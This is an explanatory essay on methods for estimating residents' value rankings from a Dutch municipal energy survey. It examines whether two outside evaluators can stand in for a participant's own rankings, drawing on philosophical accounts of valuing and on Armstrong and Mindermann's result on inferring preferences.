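# Whether a few outside evaluators can stand in for a person's own value preferences

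## How a person's values are estimated, and why evaluators are asked to judge the estimates

Value inference is the attempt to work out which values people hold, and how they rank them, from their choices, words or other behaviour. A value here is a standard that a person uses to justify choices, such as cost-effectiveness or self-determination. Most people would endorse both of these, but they differ in which they put first. A value preference is a person's ranking of one value against another in a given context, and it can change when the context does. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman who values online privacy but may still put social recognition first when she shares a photo of her conference talk.

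Suppose a computer program takes in one resident's answers to a survey on energy policy and outputs "this resident ranks self-determination above cost-effectiveness". This is hard to check, because there is no record of residents' true rankings and the resident may never have compared the two values. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) points out that value preferences are often implicit even for the people who have them. To show that the program works, its builders still need a criterion, meaning whatever an estimate is scored against.

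Siebert and colleagues showed two outsiders (the evaluators) what residents (the participants) had chosen and written, and asked them how each participant ranked certain pairs of values. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) kept the same evaluation in an extended paper, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, whose journal version came out in 2025.

### Why policy-makers want a ranking

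A tally of votes over policy options shows which options people prefer, but not why. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a household that installed solar panels, which may have been motivated by sustainability, a lower electricity bill, both, or neither. A government drafting a subsidy would benefit from knowing the reason, partly because value preferences tend to be stable and so are relevant to later decisions too.

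Kaptein (2020), in *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining*, a master's thesis from inside the survey project, interviewed people involved in the municipality's energy planning. He reports that values appealed to them mainly because people can discuss values without immediately negotiating over solutions. One councillor expected values to become prerequisites of the process, since the participants were not deciding on a specific option. The interviewees also wanted the arguments behind the values, because they considered values alone hard to turn into policy instruments.

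Critics have called the standard values questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context, so the Delft group preferred to start from what people choose and say about a concrete decision. Kaptein put the time needed to read and label texts by hand at four hours per hundred, and a sister survey on relaxing the Dutch coronavirus measures drew more than 30,000 participants, which is why researchers are interested in using programs for this work.

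*Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* divides the work into identifying the values relevant to a decision, estimating each person's ranking of them, and aggregating the rankings into one for society. An error about one resident may cancel out in the aggregate, but it still matters if the program is supposed to discuss the result with that resident, as in the system the Delft group had in mind.

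### The survey in Súdwest-Fryslân

According to TU Delft's *The future of energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in the Dutch province of Friesland, wanted residents' advice on its energy plans and hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. The consultation ran in April and May 2020, and Spruit and Mouter (2020) reported the results that June in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*. It was part of a three-step process that began with a small citizens' panel, as Itten and Mouter (2022) describe in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*.

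The format was a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online tool that puts members of the public in the decision-maker's seat. Each of the 1,376 participants had 100 points to divide over six options:

1. The municipality takes the lead and unburdens residents.
2. Residents do it themselves.
3. The market decides.
4. Large-scale generation takes place in a small number of places.
5. The region bets on storage and becomes "the battery of the Netherlands".
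6. The region becomes a major energy supplier for the country.

TU Delft explains in its account of the survey that the designers, who had consulted 45 citizens, wrote these to draw out reactions, not as concrete plans. The first two were the most popular, averaging about 29 and 22 points.

Participants could then write a motivation, a text explaining their choice, for each option they had given points to. One supporter of the second option wrote that residents "should have full say and control over their living environment". A total of 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations, and the other 500 gave points without writing any.

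Four annotators (Kaptein, Shannon Spruit and two student assistants) then labeled the texts to turn them into data. Their role differs from that of the evaluators, who later judge how a person ranks values. The annotators began without a fixed list and noted any keyword that seemed related to a value, which left them with 589 different labels. They grouped the 121 labels that occurred at least three times into 17 values, then added an eighteenth when they found they needed it.

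Kaptein says that one of the 18 categories, which covers remarks for and against the market, is not really a value. He also notes that one annotator might mark a value when 70 per cent sure that the text implies it, while another waits until 90 per cent sure. He measured agreement between pairs of annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give, and the annotators averaged 0.42. The labels therefore already contain a fair amount of interpretation before any method estimates a ranking from them.

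For their experiments Siebert and colleagues kept only the most frequent values, with a cut-off of 250 annotations. Five remained:

- cost-effectiveness (509 annotations), which covers money well spent and no waste
- nature and landscape (433), above all the preservation of the Frisian landscape
- leadership (458), meaning that some person or organisation takes charge
- cooperation (307) between residents, groups and organisations
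- self-determination (391), the chance for residents to make their own energy decisions and carry them out

Liscio and colleagues excluded "Necessity", even though its 431 annotations met the threshold, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. Its description (certain technical steps are necessary) supports their judgment.

They present the short list as a simplification for demonstrating the methods, which is reasonable, but a ranking of only five values can leave out the one a person cares about most. For example, the fair distribution of benefits and burdens had 185 annotations and missed the cutoff, even though TU Delft lists it among the six main conclusions of the whole consultation. Participants raised it mostly when the survey asked about their concerns and much less when they explained their points, and the estimation methods use only the explanations.

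### From points and texts to a ranking

To estimate values from points, the researchers need to know which values are relevant to each option. They record this in the value-option matrix, a table with a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell holds a 1 if the value is relevant to the option and a 0 if it is not. The researchers enter a 1 if at least 20 motivations, across all participants, mention that value in support of that option. Every participant starts with the same matrix.

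The choice-based method, which the papers call C, estimates value preferences from choices alone. For each value it adds up the points that the participant gave to all the options where the matrix has a 1. In symbols, with VO for the matrix and C for the list of points, the scores are U = VO × Cᵀ, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Liscio and colleagues work through a participant who divides the points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20):

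| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents themselves (20) | Market decides (30) | Large-scale, few places (20) | Storage (0) | National supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| v2 Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| v3 Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| v4 Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
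| v5 Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for instance, totals 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The estimated ranking, from highest to lowest, is cost-effectiveness (v1), cooperation (v4), nature and landscape (v2), leadership (v3), and self-determination (v5).

The top row shows a serious weakness in method C, which doesn't measure how much an individual values cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it always receives all 100 points, and method C ranks it first or joint first for every participant, whatever that participant chose. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this.

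The matrix also doesn't show whether an option supports a value or works against it. A 1 records only that the value is relevant to the option, but the sum counts every point given to the option as a point for the value. Landscape has a 1 under "national supplier", so this participant's 20 points for that option count in favour of landscape, although some residents opposed the option because they feared it would ruin the landscape. The authors acknowledge that a choice can work against a value, but leave the correction to later work.

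A single cell in the matrix can change how a participant's values rank. The matrix in Siebert and colleagues has a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation, where the journal version has a 0. The 0 fits the rule, since only 17 motivations made that link. With the earlier matrix, the same participant's cooperation score would be 100, and cooperation would tie for first place.

The motivation-based method, M, ignores the points and ranks values by how often each appears in the participant's motivations. When a participant writes little, the ranking is mostly ties. For example, if the participant in the table wrote only one motivation, for the market option, and the annotators found only leadership in it, method M would rank leadership first and leave the other four values tied at zero.

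So the points and the text can conflict, and the remaining methods use the text to correct the points in different ways. The reason for favouring the text comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. What people value should therefore appear in their explanations of their choices.

**Motivations as tie-breakers (TB).** This method only breaks ties in an existing ranking, normally the one from method C. If two values are tied and the participant's motivations mention only one of them, that value is ranked higher. For example, a participant who divides the points as (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0) has leadership and cooperation tied at 80. If their motivations mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation is ranked higher.

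**Motivations over choices (MC).** In this method, a participant's written motivations can override their points. When the motivation for an option mentions a value that method C ranked low, MC treats the matrix as wrong for this person about any higher-ranked values they did not mention, and changes those values' 1s to 0s in that option's column. For the participant with the single motivation, leadership ranked fourth, so cost-effectiveness and cooperation both lose their 30 points from the market option (landscape had none there to lose). The new scores are 70 for cost-effectiveness, 70 for landscape, 60 for leadership, 50 for cooperation and 30 for self-determination, which puts leadership above cooperation but still below cost-effectiveness.

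The description of MC and its printed algorithm do not quite match. In the description, only values that the motivation does not mention lose their cells. The algorithm lacks that check, so a higher-ranked value would lose its cell even if the same motivation mentioned it.

**Motivations against each other (MO)** resolves conflicts between a participant's stated reasons. A participant may give leadership as the reason for the first option and self-determination as the reason for the second, while the matrix marks both values as relevant to both options. Taken literally, the first explanation implies that leadership matters more, and the second implies the reverse. MO treats each of these values as relevant only to the option where the participant named it, so it removes the 1 for self-determination under the first option and the 1 for leadership under the second.

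MC and MO only turn ones into zeros, so neither can credit an option's points to a value that the shared matrix marks 0 for that option. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a participant supports the storage option and names cooperation as the reason, but the shared matrix has a 0 for cooperation under storage. MC takes the storage points away from cost-effectiveness but does not give them to cooperation.

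The combined method runs MO, then MC, then TB, each working on the output of the one before. TB comes last because it does not change the matrix. The authors tried MO and MC in both orders and kept the one that gave consistently better results. On average, the combination reduces the number of ones in a participant's matrix from 21 to about 16. The result is more individual than the common starting point, but it may not be closer to what the participant thinks.

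### What the two evaluators did

The methods give different rankings for the same person. For the participant with the single motivation, method C ranks cooperation above leadership, while M and MC rank them the other way round. C and MC rank cost-effectiveness above leadership, while M ranks it below. The survey can't settle which ranking is right, because participants were never asked to rank their values.

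The researchers therefore brought in two evaluators, who worked independently. Both already knew about values and this particular survey, but the papers do not name them or give further background. They saw each participant's division of points and the raw text of the written motivations that the annotators had labelled. They did not see the rankings the methods had produced, and the researchers did not describe the methods to them.

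The evaluators then got a pair of values, say leadership and cooperation, and had to judge how this participant ranked them. There were four possible answers:

- the first value ranks higher
- the second value ranks higher
- the two rank equally
- "I do not know", for cases where the evaluator found too little information to compare them

The evaluators judged up to four pairs per participant, a limit that balanced learning enough about each person against covering more people. The researchers drew the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods diverged, because pairs on which every method agrees can't help to choose between them. The pairs are therefore not a representative sample of everything the methods estimate. The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons in total. They agreed on less than half of the pairs that both judged. When they agreed, the combined method matched them more than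 two and a half times as often as method C did.

In describing the procedure, Liscio and colleagues say they aim to see how far the methods estimate value preferences "similarly to the human evaluators". They expected that rankings which mirror human intuition might give participants meaningful feedback. In the abstract, they make a larger claim, that dealing with conflicts between choices and motivations "improves the estimation of an individual's value preferences". Agreement with the evaluators supports that claim only if their judgement can stand in for the participant's own ranking, which the evaluation does not test.

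The authors list among their limitations that they used a survey that had already closed, and that the subjectivity of third-party annotation and evaluation limits the validity of their results. They suggest that a more diverse set of annotators might help, but that "the most effective approach would be to consult the participants themselves". Siebert and colleagues had already left direct feedback from participants to future experiments, though they included it in their diagram of the finished system, where the program shows the user its estimate with the question "Is that correct?"

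## What would make a comparison of someone's values correct

Anke, a hypothetical resident of Súdwest-Fryslân, gives 60 of her 100 points to "residents do it themselves" and 40 to "the market decides". She writes a motivation only for the residents' option: "It's cheaper if people arrange it themselves, and no money gets wasted." An evaluator has to judge whether Anke ranks self-determination above cost-effectiveness.

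All the estimation methods rank cost-effectiveness above self-determination. The choice-based method gives them 100 and 60 points respectively. The motivation-based method counts one mention of cost-effectiveness and none of self-determination. The other methods start from the points and use the text only to favour values that the participant mentioned, so they can't reverse the order. This agreement is weak evidence about Anke's values, because the choice-based method would have ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first however she had distributed her points.

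An evaluator who looks at the 60 points may answer self-determination, and one who looks at the sentence may answer cost-effectiveness. To tell which is right, a researcher needs an account of what it means for Anke to rank one value above another. The survey papers don't give one. Liscio and colleagues write that a value system "internally defines the importance the values have to a person", which leaves open what that importance is. Philosophers and economists have given several accounts, which can imply different rankings of Anke's values.

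### What she would choose

On one account, a value preference is a disposition to choose. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed preferences". On this account, Anke ranks self-determination above cost-effectiveness if she would choose more say at a higher cost over less say at a lower cost. Her 60 points don't show whether she would, because she believes the residents' option gives her both more say and a lower bill. There may well be a fact about what she would choose, but she didn't face that choice in the survey.

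An evaluator would need to see Anke choose when the two values conflict, and to know what she believes about the options. Suppose her village can have a solar field that residents own, or a commercial one that saves each household 50 euros a year. If the evaluator judged that she ranks self-determination higher, but she picks the commercial field knowing these terms, the evaluator was wrong, at least when 50 euros a year is at stake.

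Anke might pay 5 euros a year for local ownership and refuse to pay 500. She trades one value against the other, so "self-determination above cost-effectiveness" describes her preference only once the amounts are fixed. The other accounts have the same problem, because the strength of a reason also depends on how much is at stake. A researcher could fix the amounts in the question ("would she accept a bill 10 per cent higher?"), but the survey's evaluators compared the values without any amounts.

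Choices can also differ from values when something interferes. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker, who lists tiredness, illness, apathy and despair among the conditions in which people can see all the good they could achieve and still lack the will to pursue it. Anke may care a great deal about a village energy project but give 40 points to the market because she is worn out and can't face another committee. Smith holds that a person who judges an option desirable either has some motivation to take it or is, in that respect, irrational. So choices normally follow value judgements, but an evaluator has to know whether something is interfering in a particular case.

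Liscio and colleagues cite a related argument by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that nobody can work out both what a person prefers and how rational they are from behaviour alone. The same division of points could come from a resident who pursues one set of values well or one who pursues a different set badly. To tell them apart, the researcher has to add an assumption or another kind of evidence. Liscio and colleagues add the written motivations.

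Even simple desires show up in feelings and thoughts as well as actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, but she will also find the thought of tea pleasant and keep thinking about it. By the same reasoning, Anke's irritation at a plan the municipality imposed on her village would be evidence of what she values, even if she never got to choose anything.

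### What she would state

The simplest criterion for a correct ranking is the answer Anke would give if asked directly which of the two values matters more to her in decisions about energy. The confirmation question that Siebert and colleagues plan for their finished system works roughly this way.

Nobody asked Anke to rank the two values. Her sentence makes "cost-effectiveness" only slightly the better guess, since explaining one choice is a different task from ranking two values. On this account, the evaluator needs only whatever helps predict her answer. Asking her would show whether the evaluator was wrong, which makes this account the easiest to test.

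The drawback is that Anke could then never be mistaken about her own ranking. If she said "cost" on Monday and then, after rereading her answers on Tuesday, said "no, I had that wrong", we would have to count this as a new preference, not a correction. Liscio and colleagues leave room for something closer to a correction. When a participant's points and words conflict, they would first check whether the program misread the text. If it did not, the participant may have had a different idea of which values an option serves, or may have failed to act on values he or she holds. In either case, they propose to guide the participant through self-reflection, with the chance to change the choices or add to the explanation. A researcher who allows for such mistakes is treating a self-report as fallible evidence about something else.

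### What weighs in her deliberation

The survey authors take their own account from the essay "Valuing" by Scheffler, in *Equality and Tradition*, where he separates valuing a thing from wanting it and from wanting to want it. To value something, on his account, a person needs four things together:

- a belief that it is good or worthy
- a susceptibility to emotions about it, which vary with the context
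- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited
- a disposition to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action, in contexts where they are relevant

For Anke, valuing self-determination means thinking it good for villagers to run their own energy supply, getting angry when a developer arrives with a finished plan, thinking that anger justified, and counting "we would decide this ourselves" in favour of an option when she compares several. The survey methods draw on only the last of these four conditions. An evaluator who reads one sentence about cost learns almost nothing about the other three.

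The account also explains what it is to value something, but not what it is to value one thing more than another. Anke could easily meet all four conditions for both values. A ranking also requires that considerations of one kind outweigh those of the other when they conflict. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Smith describes deliberation as people judging their options desirable in this or that respect and then concluding which is desirable all things considered. The weight of a value would show in that final step. Anke ranks self-determination higher if she concludes in favour of the residents' field because residents would decide, although she has noticed that it costs more. This differs from the choice account because her reason matters. If she picked the residents' field because she disliked the commercial developer, her choice would be the same but her ranking might be different.

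To judge this, an evaluator would need a record of her thinking, such as a recording of her talking through all six options, including those she rejects. If she says in it that the village scheme costs more and that this doesn't put her off, the evaluator was wrong to say "cost-effectiveness ranks higher". On this account, her actual sentence does favour cost-effectiveness, because she gives cost as a reason, but we can't tell from it whether she left out a weightier one.

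Cost-effectiveness raises a further problem. Tenen, writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of other things, and notes that Scheffler's account is of "noninstrumental" valuing. Most people want to avoid waste because of what else the money could do, though some also value thrift for itself. If Anke cares about low costs only so that money will be left for the village school, Scheffler's account doesn't cover her attitude to cost-effectiveness. The comparison that matters to her is between self-determination and the school, which isn't on the list of five values.

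### What she would endorse on reflection

People sometimes have desires they would rather not act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him. On Frankfurt's view, the addict sides with his wish to resist, even if he then takes the drug. Anke might be in a milder version of this position. She grew up in a household that was always behind on its bills, and worry about money still drives many of her decisions, though she wishes it influenced her less. She would then choose the cheaper field, write about cost and argue mainly in terms of it, but a reflective account of her values would rank self-determination higher, because that is the ranking she wants to live by.

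Liscio and colleagues cite Frankfurt and Scheffler among philosophers who deny that valuing can be reduced to desiring. They argue that one can value someone's leadership skills without desiring them for oneself. This works against a crude version of the reduction, but a defender can reply that one desires that the other person have and use those skills. Citing Frankfurt is also slightly odd, since the cited essay explains a person's commitments through desires about desires.

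Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from a schematic definition in which something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis says that to use this definition, we must first settle what valuing is, what category of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is a necessary truth or some weaker kind. He takes valuing to be desiring to desire, and ideal conditions to be those in which a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

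Lewis's definition concerns what is a value for "us", so it has to be adapted before it applies to one resident's ranking. The natural adaptation is that Anke's true ranking is the one she would have if she could vividly imagine what each value amounts to in practice. She would have to picture the evenings in the cooperative's board meetings, the quarrel with a neighbour over where the panels go, and having no vote when the turbines go up behind her house. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. Under the adapted definition, too, Anke could misjudge her own ranking, and an evaluator who contradicted her could be right.

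No evaluator can observe Anke under ideal conditions. The nearest practical substitute would be a citizens' panel that gave her information and time for discussion, and asked for her ranking before and after. If she left with a settled view that contradicted the evaluator's, that would be strong evidence against the evaluator's view.

Anke's view after the panel would not be decisive, for two reasons. A panel led by an energy cooperative might leave her with a different settled view than one led by the municipality's accountants, and the researcher would then have to decide which view came closer to the ideal. The panel may also change her ranking instead of uncovering it. Liscio and colleagues themselves cite the Deliberative Value Formation model of Jasper Kenter and colleagues, in which deliberation helps to form values. If that is so, Anke's view after the panel is poor evidence of how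 she ranked the two values when she filled in the survey.

So Anke could choose the more expensive village field, tell an interviewer that cost matters most, think mainly about cost when comparing plans, and on reflection wish that she thought about it less. Two evaluators using different accounts could then give opposite answers without either misreading her. The survey project doesn't use a single account. The choice-based method assumes that participants' choices fully match their value preferences, the motivation-based method relies on Scheffler, and the advice to consult the participants makes most sense if their statements have some authority. (The next section discusses another view, on which a ranking is hers because the best interpretation of her words and choices attributes it to her.) Whoever designs such a test has to pick an account and tell the evaluators which one.

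### From valuing something to mentioning it

Siebert and colleagues sum up Scheffler's account as "valuing is deliberatively consequential", so they expect the values behind a deliberate choice to show up in the motivation. For example, they expect Alice, the woman in their privacy example, to mention privacy when she and her friends discuss careless sharing on social media. They add that if she never considers privacy relevant to what she does, she probably doesn't value it.

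Scheffler's account supports the remark about never considering privacy, but it is much less clear that it supports the expectation that Alice will mention privacy. His condition is about what a person treats as a reason, and someone can treat something as a reason without mentioning it. The methods also go further than the example, because they rely on silence in a few lines of survey text, whereas Alice was having a conversation about something that threatens her privacy. The inference also depends on the participant having deliberated about values, and the survey doesn't check whether Anke did.

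People sometimes leave out a value because it seems too obvious to state. Anke supported the option called "residents do it themselves". She may have felt that the title was already an argument for self-determination and that the text box was for whatever else she had to add. But in the survey papers, annotators marked self-determination 305 times under this option and cost-effectiveness 85 times. Since many of the option's supporters did write down the obvious reason, Anke's silence about it is somewhat informative.

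But the same counts suggest that people take their reasons partly from the wording of the options. Those 305 mentions are 78 per cent of all mentions of self-determination in the survey. Similarly, 349 of the 458 mentions of leadership are under the option in which the municipality takes the lead. It would be surprising if participants cared about leadership almost only when an option's description mentioned it. Part of the pattern arises because people who value leadership tend to support that option and explain why. Even so, a value that no option describes is less likely to appear in anyone's text.

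Participants may also choose a reason because it sounds good. Anke was writing to a municipality about public policy, and hardly anyone would object to "no money gets wasted" as a reason. Mentions of cost-effectiveness are spread fairly evenly over the six options, with 58 to 102 for each. This could be because people really do weigh costs whatever they are choosing, or because cost is a respectable reason to give for any choice.

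Smith, discussing the philosopher Philippa Foot, distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it, which involves wanting to follow it. A person can recognise the rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person, without embracing it. Anke may likewise recognise that citizens ought to care about public money, and write accordingly, while the thought has little influence on her.

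Anke may also have found her reason after she divided her points. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people tend to reason afterwards to justify them. In his best-known example, people condemn a harmless case of incest, fail to defend any of their reasons, and go on condemning it. The survey makes this kind of justification more likely, because participants divided their points before explaining them. If Anke liked the residents' option at first sight and then looked for something to write, we learn from her sentence which argument came to mind, but perhaps little about why she gave the 60 points.

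Counting mentions would create another problem even if every participant were perfectly candid. Suppose Anke had spread her points across four options and written a motivation for each. She gives three options 10 points each and notes under each that the plan is affordable. She gives the residents' option 70 points and writes, "What matters most by far is that we decide for ourselves." The motivation-based method counts each mention equally, so it scores cost-effectiveness three and self-determination one, and ranks cost-effectiveness higher. It ignores both the points she gave each option and the words "most by far." Scheffler's account doesn't support ranking values this way, because how often a reason comes up is different from how much it counts.

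Liscio and colleagues respond to Haidt in a footnote, writing that they focus on valuing "as a deliberative process to support and legitimize participation" and do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a fair answer to part of the problem. A council that has to justify a policy to residents has good reason to care about the considerations residents are willing to offer, whether or not those considerations caused anyone's choice. If Anke stands by her sentence about cost, the council can use it even if she thought of it after she had chosen.

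The reply does, however, narrow the estimates to the priorities that participants would defend in public, so a researcher who accepts it should ask the evaluators about those priorities. It also makes the role of the points harder to explain, because most of the methods start from the points, and these may well reflect the quick intuitions that the reply excludes. And it answers only the worry about causes, since someone who deliberates carefully can still leave the obvious unsaid or mention a minor consideration more often than a major one.

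### When there is no ranking to find

Judging an evaluator's comparison right or wrong assumes that the person already has a ranking for it to match. Research on how people form preferences gives reasons to doubt that they always do. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people preferred the safer gamble when choosing between the two but put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each separately, so their choices and prices implied opposite rankings. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than reporting one they already had, and that the form of the question influences the result.

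The energy survey asked participants to divide points among options and to explain the division. Dividing points draws attention to the options and what they would be like, while explaining it draws attention to arguments. Anke may have leaned towards self-determination during the first task and towards cost-effectiveness during the second, without having a stable ranking of the two. An evaluator who said that either value ranks higher for her would then be wrong.

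Conflicting answers alone don't prove that Anke constructed her ranking when asked, since she may have misread an option or been careless. A researcher could learn more by asking her to compare the two values in several formats, in varying order, and again some weeks later. If her answers depend on the format in a regular way, favoring self-determination whenever she divides points and cost whenever she explains herself, that suggests she is constructing them. If they vary with no pattern, she may be answering carelessly or find the two values close together. If she gives the same answer every time, it is reasonable to assume she had a ranking all along, though she might just be remembering her earlier answers.

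Construction can also be partial. Anke may be certain that she would never accept a scheme that could bankrupt the village, and that she would pay a euro a month for a vote, but have settled nothing in between. The evaluator can then be right or wrong only about the extremes.

A test's criterion therefore has to specify the procedure that produces the ranking. Anke has, or would have, a "ranking she gives when she compares the two values directly, after reading her own answers", and an evaluator can predict it. It would be a mistake to present the result as the ranking she held before anyone asked. The dialogue that the survey proposes has this problem. If a program tells Anke that cost-effectiveness matters more to her and asks her to confirm it, she may be ranking the two values for the first time when she says yes.

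### Equal, incomparable and unknown

Anke might also think about the two values for a long time, with all the information she could want, and still not put either first. They might still not be equal for her, and the researcher can check this. Suppose she finds neither the resident-owned solar field nor the commercial one, which saves her 50 euros a year, better than the other. The researcher then raises the saving to 60 euros. If the two offers had been equal, the extra 10 euros should make her prefer the commercial field, so if she still finds neither better, they were not equal.

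The philosopher Joseph Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incomparability, where neither option is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that some such options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to Anke's choice, her argument begins with a residents' field so badly run that the commercial one is clearly better. One then improves the residents' field in small steps until it is as good as the one in the original offer. Chang holds that a single small improvement can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. If that is right, the original pair must be comparable too, although neither is better and they are not equal. Critics answer that a long series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion, as in the puzzle about removing a heap of sand grain by grain.

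Whoever is right, the extra 10 euros rule out only equality. Anke may also fail to respond to them because one field is better by her own standards and she hasn't worked out which. More time or information could help her then, but not if the two fields were incomparable. An evaluator's ignorance is different, since Anke may know her ranking while the evaluator has only one sentence to go on.

The survey's formal definitions leave no room for most of this. Siebert and colleagues define a ranking as total, meaning that for any two values, at least one ranks as high as the other. If each ranks as high as the other, the two are equal. Two incomparable values would be a pair for which neither holds, and the definition excludes such pairs. The authors acknowledge that people may find some values incomparable, and say that they use total rankings as an initial step because fairly aggregating incomplete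 ones is difficult. (In its review of related work, the journal version describes its preferences as "partially ordered", which would allow for incomparable values, but its definition is still total.)

Difficulty with aggregation is a reason to simplify what the methods produce. It doesn't require the evaluators to answer in the same terms, and the form they used offered only two ways of not putting one value first:

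| Anke's situation | How one could tell | Answer on the form |
|---|---|---|
| The two values are equal for her | A small gain for one side settles the matter | "The two rank equally" |
| They are incomparable or on a par | A small gain changes nothing, and neither does more information or time | None |
| She has not formed a ranking | Her answer depends on how the question is put | None |
| She has a ranking that the evaluator can't make out | She can state it when asked, or it shows in further choices | "I do not know" |

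An evaluator who believes that Anke has no ranking has to pick an answer that means something else. "The two rank equally" would credit her with a judgement she hasn't made. It would also match any method that returns a tie. The motivation-based method returns one for leadership and cooperation because Anke wrote about neither, which doesn't show that she finds them equally important.

"I do not know" also fits badly, because it means the evaluator had too little information, and an evaluator who thinks a participant has no ranking may have plenty. Liscio and colleagues discarded these responses, 281 of the 1,047, before they compared the methods with the evaluators. This removed any responses given because a participant seemed to have no ranking, along with those given because the evaluator had too little to read.

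## Whether outside judgement can be the standard and not only evidence

On the accounts of valuing considered so far, what Anke values is determined by what she herself would choose, state, weigh or endorse. An evaluator's answer is then evidence of what she values, and may be wrong. A defender of evaluators can go further and argue that nobody can infer what Anke values from what she does without first judging how sensibly she acts, and that other people are the only known source of such judgements. On the boldest version of this view, what good judges conclude about her ranking determines what her ranking is.

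### Opposite values can produce the same behaviour

The case for treating outside judgement as the standard starts with a mathematical result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) treat a person as a combination of two parts. The reward, R, gives each possible action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then p(R), and an observer who sees only that behaviour has to infer both parts from it.

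Take Anke's choice between the residents' solar field and the cheaper commercial one, and suppose she knows the terms and picks the residents' field. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for residents' field | Reward for commercial field | What she picks | What she would value more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Residents' field | Self-determination |
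| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Residents' field | Cost-effectiveness |
| Indifferent: takes the residents' field whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Residents' field | Neither |

In the second row, Anke wants the cheaper field but always does what she wants least, so the two reversals cancel out. In the third, she wants nothing and acts from a fixed habit.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and each row can be extended to cover all of that behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show the risk of acting on the estimate. Whatever a would-be helper does, there is some reward the helper can't rule out under which the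 person loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

Nobody would seriously believe the second or third row about Anke. But her choices alone give no reason to reject them.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Scientists face the same problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether choosing the simplest would also work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

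This measure barely separates the first row from the second. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behaviour. Adding a short instruction that flips both signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and the same instruction turns it back, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of that instruction. A preference for short programs therefore gives no serious reason to think that Anke wants what she picks rather than the reverse.

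The indifferent pair is even simpler. Any pair that fits Anke's behaviour can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent pair is a description of the behaviour with a reward of zero attached, so it is close to that minimum complexity. So is a pair in which Anke is perfectly rational and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. On that reading she never makes a mistake, so even if she misreads an option and gives it 30 points by accident, giving it 30 points counts as what she wanted.

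Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones, partly because a reasonable pair has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many details like this. The conjecture is still open to doubt, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the reasonable pair might turn out to be the shortest way of generating it. Even then, the same pair with both signs flipped would be about as short, so simplicity would not determine the direction of Anke's preference.

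The result also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-character program, though the designer would first have to know which pair was reasonable.

The same trick is possible in physics, where one could also reverse a law and its inputs together. This does little harm to a physicist who mainly wants predictions, because the two theories predict the same things. All three rows of the table also make the same prediction, that Anke picks the residents' field, but a council that wants to give her more of what she values has to know which row is true.

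### A choice rule that settles the direction

Recovering people's values from their choices requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that can't be deduced from observation.

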